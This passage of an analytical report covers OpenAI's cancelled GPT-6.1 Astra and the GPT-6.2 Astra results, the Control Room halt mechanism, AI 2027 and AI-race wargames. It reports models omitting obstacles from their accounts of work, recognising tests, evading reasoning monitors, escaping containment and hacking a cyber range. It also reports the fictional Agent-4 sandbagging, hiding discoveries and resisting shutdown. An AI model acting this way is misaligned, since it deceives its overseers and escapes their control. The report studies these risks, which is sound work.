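The training pauses may have set OpenAI back more than the cancelled launch did. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. Cancelling a launch loses sales immediately, while delaying a large training run can reduce a company's lead months later. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. This is the risk described in the race models, though OpenAI's largest run was moving again within ten days of the announcement.

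### What GPT-6.2 Astra shows about the delay

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, between two and six weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

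The workplace result suggests that OpenAI made progress on keeping the model within its permissions, but the model's honesty about its work remains a concern. Failing to mention a missing file is less serious than lying about its actions, but it is close to one of the faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but those instructions may not help people who use the model in other software.

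The similar scores on other tests are also less reassuring than they look, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in real use. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

It is also better at hacking. AISI put both models on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted attack route and told them to take over its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

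| Typical successful run | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Cost | $429 | $168 |

The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a badly configured router made the job easier than AISI intended. The comparison between the two models is still useful, because a model that breaks the rules as often as its predecessor but works almost three times as fast can do more damage before anyone stops it.

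Without scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders can't measure how much of its problem OpenAI fixed. On the public evidence, the delay spared users a worse-behaved model, and a few weeks later they got one about as well aligned as the model they already had. That made the short delay worthwhile, but it wasn't a big advance in safety.

### Safety cases, named approvers and the 35-second halt

On September 29, the day after the cancellation, OpenAI published guidelines for making safety cases before it trains a model with reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three main parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Under the guidelines, developers should track whether models recognize tests, set limits that block further progress, and store records of what agents do in a form nobody can edit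 later.

According to thezvi's summary, the guidelines also call for recorded dissent, including pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must approve the decision. The company should also be able to pause a run and roll it back, and should investigate if something goes wrong.

Named approvers make it harder for everyone to assume somebody else has checked. But all three approvers work for OpenAI, and the research lead may badly want the run to go ahead. thezvi would add the board and some of the technical staff, who would bring different interests. Recording dissent could also help, especially after the October dismissals, but only if employees believe they can object safely.

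OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Before the September escape, OpenAI had written down its assumption that the model couldn't reach the internet. The assumption was wrong, but having it in writing made it obvious afterward which part of the safety argument had failed.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't settle whether a finished model should launch. OpenAI has other checks for that. By September it already required Astra models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then to go through a period of limited internal use. Finished models must also pass its stage-by-stage safety reviews. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow its releases.

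The 35-second halt, part of the system OpenAI calls Control Room, deals with a narrower problem. Raj explains how it works:

1. A researcher starts a job, which gets an identification number from Control Room. Any research job that uses AI agents must have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether Control Room still authorizes that number.
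3. If a monitoring system decides that the job should stop, it sends the number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated.
4. The next check fails, and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software temporarily stores earlier authorizations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI wants to eliminate the delay, but it matters much less than the time it takes to decide whether to halt a run. In September, the run continued for two and a half hours after a person saw the alert. Control Room would have prevented most of that extra time only if the monitors had ordered the halt themselves, or if staff had known they were supposed to do so.

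On November 16, OpenAI also signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavorable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than Altman promised in September, when he said OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access.

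Frequent launches leave little time for all these checks. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an essay on October 3 that the company rushes from one launch to the next with too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* adds that he wants AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with backup systems that catch human mistakes. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due soon after GPT-6 Astra, so cancelling it gave staff some of the time Robinson thought they lacked.

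### Should OpenAI make this decision alone?

Several academics welcomed the cancellation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called it "great news" that a company would stop a release when safety tests fell short. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

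Barez also wanted independent oversight, and it is Jackson's main argument. He thinks OpenAI probably made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. The company had repeatedly failed to contain its models, and it reportedly took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. Even if OpenAI stays careful, Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to release whatever helps them catch up. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wants governments to set enforceable rules and is skeptical of companies that keep talking about slowing down.

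Jackson is right that one company's good decision is weak evidence of what its rivals will do, or of what the same company will do when it is further behind. But an outside reviewer would have to look for the right problem. The voluntary federal review set up in June tests hacking ability, so GPT-6.1 Astra could have gone through it without anyone checking whether it told users the truth. OpenAI's researchers found the fault, and any outside body would need either their results or enough access to repeat the tests.

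Jackson also expected people to suspect that OpenAI had staged the cancellation to make its technology sound powerful. The timing gives some support to that suspicion, because OpenAI announced the cancellation a day before both its conference and a White House meeting with AI executives. It also gave the press an interview but no scores. But Jackson points to signs that investors were reacting badly to safety concerns, and cancelling a major product just before a conference is an expensive way to get attention. AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra also make the reported faults quite believable. A company can cancel a model for good reasons and still enjoy the credit. Publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's failed test results beside GPT-6 Astra's results would let outsiders judge the decision.

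## Simulated decisions: the AI 2027 committee and strategy games

The public doesn't know who argued for and against cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, or how close the decision was. In fiction and games, every step of such an argument is visible, but the danger, the rival and often the options are invented. They can help explain how people reason about a rollback, but they aren't real examples of one.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is the former OpenAI researcher who spoke out about Microsoft's India test. The story splits into two endings at a committee vote on whether to keep using a suspect model.

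### The choice before the Oversight Committee

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own models to do AI research. Its main Chinese rival is the fictional DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its newest model, Agent-4, each of which thinks roughly 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make as much progress on AI methods in a week as people would in a year. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity.

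OpenBrain's safety team gathers three kinds of evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company:

- Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research tasks. Noise normally makes a model worse, so an improvement suggests that Agent-4 was doing badly on purpose.
- Probes that read the model's internal activity pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work.
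- In experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the team finds that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the problem.

None of this evidence is conclusive. The probes also raise false alarms, and the third finding means only that OpenBrain might not notice if a model were misaligned. Skeptics at the company add that Agent-4 probably couldn't do much harm, because Agent-3, the previous model, is monitoring it inside secure data centers.

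The safety team wants to roll back from Agent-4 to Agent-3 inside the company and have Agent-3 design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. OpenBrain's leaders are interested, but the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. The White House, already nervous about OpenBrain's power, changes its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees, apparently with ten voting members, judging by the vote counts. Worried researchers brief the committee, but the story does not give them a vote. Executives and less worried researchers reply that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be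 neutral and suggests a compromise: OpenBrain would give Agent-4 more safety training and closer monitoring while continuing at almost full speed.

If Agent-4 is deceptive, the extra training in this compromise may teach it to hide the warning signs. The committee would then lose its evidence without removing the danger.

The argument about China is also weaker than it sounds, because the executives treat carrying on and losing the race as the only choices. A two-week pause for testing would use up about a quarter of OpenBrain's two-month lead, and probably less, since DeepCent is moving more slowly.

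### Two endings, two votes apart

The committee in AI 2027 votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the other. Two members switching sides would turn one result into the other.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| First step after the vote | Quick fixes that make the warning signs go away | OpenBrain cuts off the memory that Agent-4's copies share |
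| Next model | Agent-5, secretly loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, less capable but easier to monitor |
| Lead over DeepCent | Grows to three months | Gone by December 2027, regained by February 2028 |
| By 2030 | AI kills almost everyone | People survive, and a small group controls the most powerful AI |

In the race ending, Agent-4 behaves more carefully after the vote and designs Agent-5 to protect its own interests. Agent-5 is very good at company politics and ensures the committee sees only evidence that encourages trust. When China offers major concessions for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" By the time the AI turns on people in 2030, nobody has the power to withdraw it.

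The slowdown committee doesn't roll back Agent-4 immediately either. Without their shared memory, copies of Agent-4 have to send each other messages in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate older copies and ask each one the same questions about its past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. The researchers conclude that Agent-4 had been hiding discoveries to make its successor loyal to itself. OpenBrain then shuts down Agent-4 and restarts older models, including Agent-3.

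All of this takes a few weeks. The committee could have ordered a short pause to run the same tests, without first deciding whether to give up the lead.

The rollback lets DeepCent catch up, because Safer-1 speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with the 70 times Agent-4 could manage. OpenBrain recovers because the president has the five next-largest American AI companies sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50%. In April 2028 some researchers again beg for more time, now to check a superintelligent model. The company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The model turns out to be safe, but even in this hopeful ending OpenBrain has taken a gamble much like the one that kills everyone in the other ending.

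Kokotajlo and colleagues first wrote the race ending, which they found most plausible, and then looked for a more hopeful branch from the same starting point. In the slowdown ending, the committee responds to public pressure and its own fears, but the public is just as angry in the race ending. The story therefore gives little reason for two members to vote differently, and the 6–4 counts are not estimates of how likely each decision is.

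### Criticisms and revisions

The race ending depends on the danger being real and on Agent-4 being able to conceal it after the vote. The slowdown ending depends on more conditions: researchers have to build an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 by January 2028, rival companies have to cooperate with the government, and China, which is considering war, has to decide against it. AI 2027 acknowledges that this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. It also calls it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4, in which case there would have been no vote.

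Readers asked why Agent-4 lets OpenBrain cut off its shared memory without fighting back. One author called this a good objection and suggested that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research but less good at politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 noticed. A reader replied that locking the memory would take planning, coding and testing, which would be hard to hide from the system in charge of cybersecurity. The author accepted that this may be a reason to consider the slowdown ending less likely. That seems right, and it also strengthens the case for acting early, because a company that waits for conclusive evidence may no longer be able to carry out a rollback.

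The AI Futures Project's later story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), changes this assumption. It explores what happens if Agent-4 resists. It also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind, because several companies were close to the lead at the start of 2026. A two-week pause would therefore use up about half of OpenBrain's lead instead of a quarter. A rollback at OpenBrain would also leave both competitors free to run models that might have the same flaw.

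Another criticism, raised in the alternative scenario *AI 202X*, is that the slowdown ending risks a power grab. Kokotajlo and colleagues share this worry. In their story, some of OpenBrain's leaders fantasize about taking over the world, and the committee lets all its members read one another's conversations with the AI so that nobody can plot in secret. Kokotajlo and colleagues prefer slowing down to racing, but they don't recommend much of what happens in the story after the decision to slow down.

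They published their own recommendation in July 2026. It calls for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, said development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. Rodriguez and Cox summarize the accompanying scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 after years of work on alignment and on spreading AI's power more widely. Such a deal would weaken the argument about DeepCent, since DeepCent would be slowing down too. But in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, talks on a deal fail in December 2027 because neither country trusts the checks or wants to look as if it is giving in. The new plan needs both governments to overcome these obstacles much earlier.

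### Intelligence Rising

In a strategy game the players make the decisions, so its designers don't fully control the ending. Academics have been developing Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI, since 2019. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes people at a table covered with cards and dice, playing the leaders of the United States and China and executives of companies including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu.

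*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) drew on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. It found that races were destabilizing and that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe. Players repeatedly reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies' interests were hard to reconcile with their governments', and sudden crises could change the course of a game.

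Cybersecurity was another recurring theme. If a rival can steal a model, withholding it from customers doesn't keep it from the rival, and the developer's lead is smaller than it looks.

Facilitators who have watched dozens of games are well placed to notice patterns like these. But a committee that knows agreements often came under strain still can't tell what share of teams slowed down, returned to an earlier model or kept racing. Facilitators may also remember a game that ended in disaster better than one in which a team quietly delayed a product.

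### The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project runs its own exercises, and *AI 2027* drew on about 25 of them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, took part in one that began in the scenario's world. Of about a dozen participants, two played the US president and his chief of staff, and one represented everyone who works on AI safety.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler explains that he played the AI and that dice decided its starting values. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. With a better roll, the AI would have shared human values, and a team that ignored every warning might have avoided disaster by luck.

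Two later games suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which government is worried about AI. In the first, the American government was more concerned about AI, and more competent, than the players thought realistic. It led an international agreement to pause for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the concerned and competent government, and would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would. China had much less leverage than the United States had in the first game, and the AIs won easily.

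The same thing happens in both endings of *AI 2027*, where China wants a mutual slowdown and can't get one. This is plausible, because a trailing country can offer to slow down but can't make the leader accept. But there were only two games, and the players changed the governments' competence as well as their level of concern. The resemblance to *AI 2027* isn't independent support either, because the group's earlier exercises helped shape that story and its later ones came from the same work.

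In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement played an adapted version of the game in Warsaw. Over four rounds and three hours, they tested whether their usual campaigns would still work if AI advanced rapidly. According to *AGI animals wargame*, moves by the great powers and shocks to the food supply repeatedly overrode their efforts. The race between superpowers dominated the game even though the players hadn't come to test it. Either the pressure to race is very strong or the game's rules produce a race regardless of who plays, and one game isn't enough to tell which.

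### Exercises with officials

The research organization RAND has run the largest series of strategy games. Girven counts 52 games across nine scenarios. Players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each game lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per game.

The players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. A facilitator, playing the national security adviser, presents a crisis and leads the discussion. According to RAND's description of the format, the group considers courses of action that its imaginary staff has prepared and recommends one to the president.

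*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four of these games, which were about a major attack. The players' response depended on who they thought was behind it. Officials who suspect a foreign government will think about retaliation, while officials who suspect an AI acting on its own have more reason to ask its developer to shut it down. An adviser who is wrong about the source could lead the committee to choose the wrong remedy.

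Other exercises have used larger groups or different roles. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten games about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident. The 119 participants included senior officials. For *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) held one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI-related crisis.

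These scenarios start after the emergency has begun. They are useful for practicing a response, but they provide little evidence about whether the same officials would have held back the model a month earlier, when they had only test results to go on and a rival was about to launch.

The choice of roles also affects how the rival behaves. In a game with only American roles, the script or the facilitator decides what China does. *Responding to the Unknown* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025) describes an April 2025 exercise in Washington about a Chinese AI breakthrough, in which some participants played Chinese roles and others represented US agencies. A person playing China can offer a deal or react to an American pause, so the US side can test its fears about the rival, at least within the game.

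| Exercise | Games | Players | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 studied | Act as government and company leaders | Cards and dice |
| AI Futures Project | About 25 before *AI 2027* | About a dozen in Adler's game | Dice set the AI's values |
| RAND series | 52 | About 13 on average | Two-hour security council meeting |
| European exercises | 3 | 15–20 senior officials | Cabinet meeting in a crisis |
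| Washington exercise | 1 | Symposium participants | American and Chinese roles |
| Animal welfare game | 1 | 19 movement leaders | Four rounds in three hours |

### From a game to a real committee

Small samples are one reason not to read these games as forecasts. If all four groups in a set of games had chosen to shut a model down, the share of similar groups that would do the same could still be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. If all 43 groups in a larger set had done so, the lower limit would be 93%.

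That calculation applies only to groups like the ones that played. People who choose to play a game about AI disasters probably worry about them more than the average executive does, and they lose no money or customers if they stop. Both differences should make players more cautious than a real release committee. But players also know that the facilitators have planned a crisis, and a bold move is more fun than asking for more testing, so the bias could go either way.

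Facilitators influence the result even when they try to stay neutral. They decide how strong the evidence looks and how far behind the rival is. In RAND's format, participants also see the staff's options before anyone speaks, and they are less likely to choose an option, such as a two-week pause, if they never hear about it.

Nobody can play a superhuman AI convincingly either. When a reader suggested several ways Agent-4 might resist a shutdown, the author replied that none had come up in the group's games and wondered if the players had lacked imagination. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare their task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A committee that practices against a human opponent may therefore be too confident that it could withdraw a model that resisted.

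A more informative experiment would give 40 groups the same evidence about the same model, but tell half of them that the nearest rival was two months behind and the other half that it was six. Each player would vote privately before and after the discussion. The results would measure how much a rival's position changes people's decisions and whether discussion makes a group more willing to roll back, though they still wouldn't predict what OpenAI or Anthropic would do.
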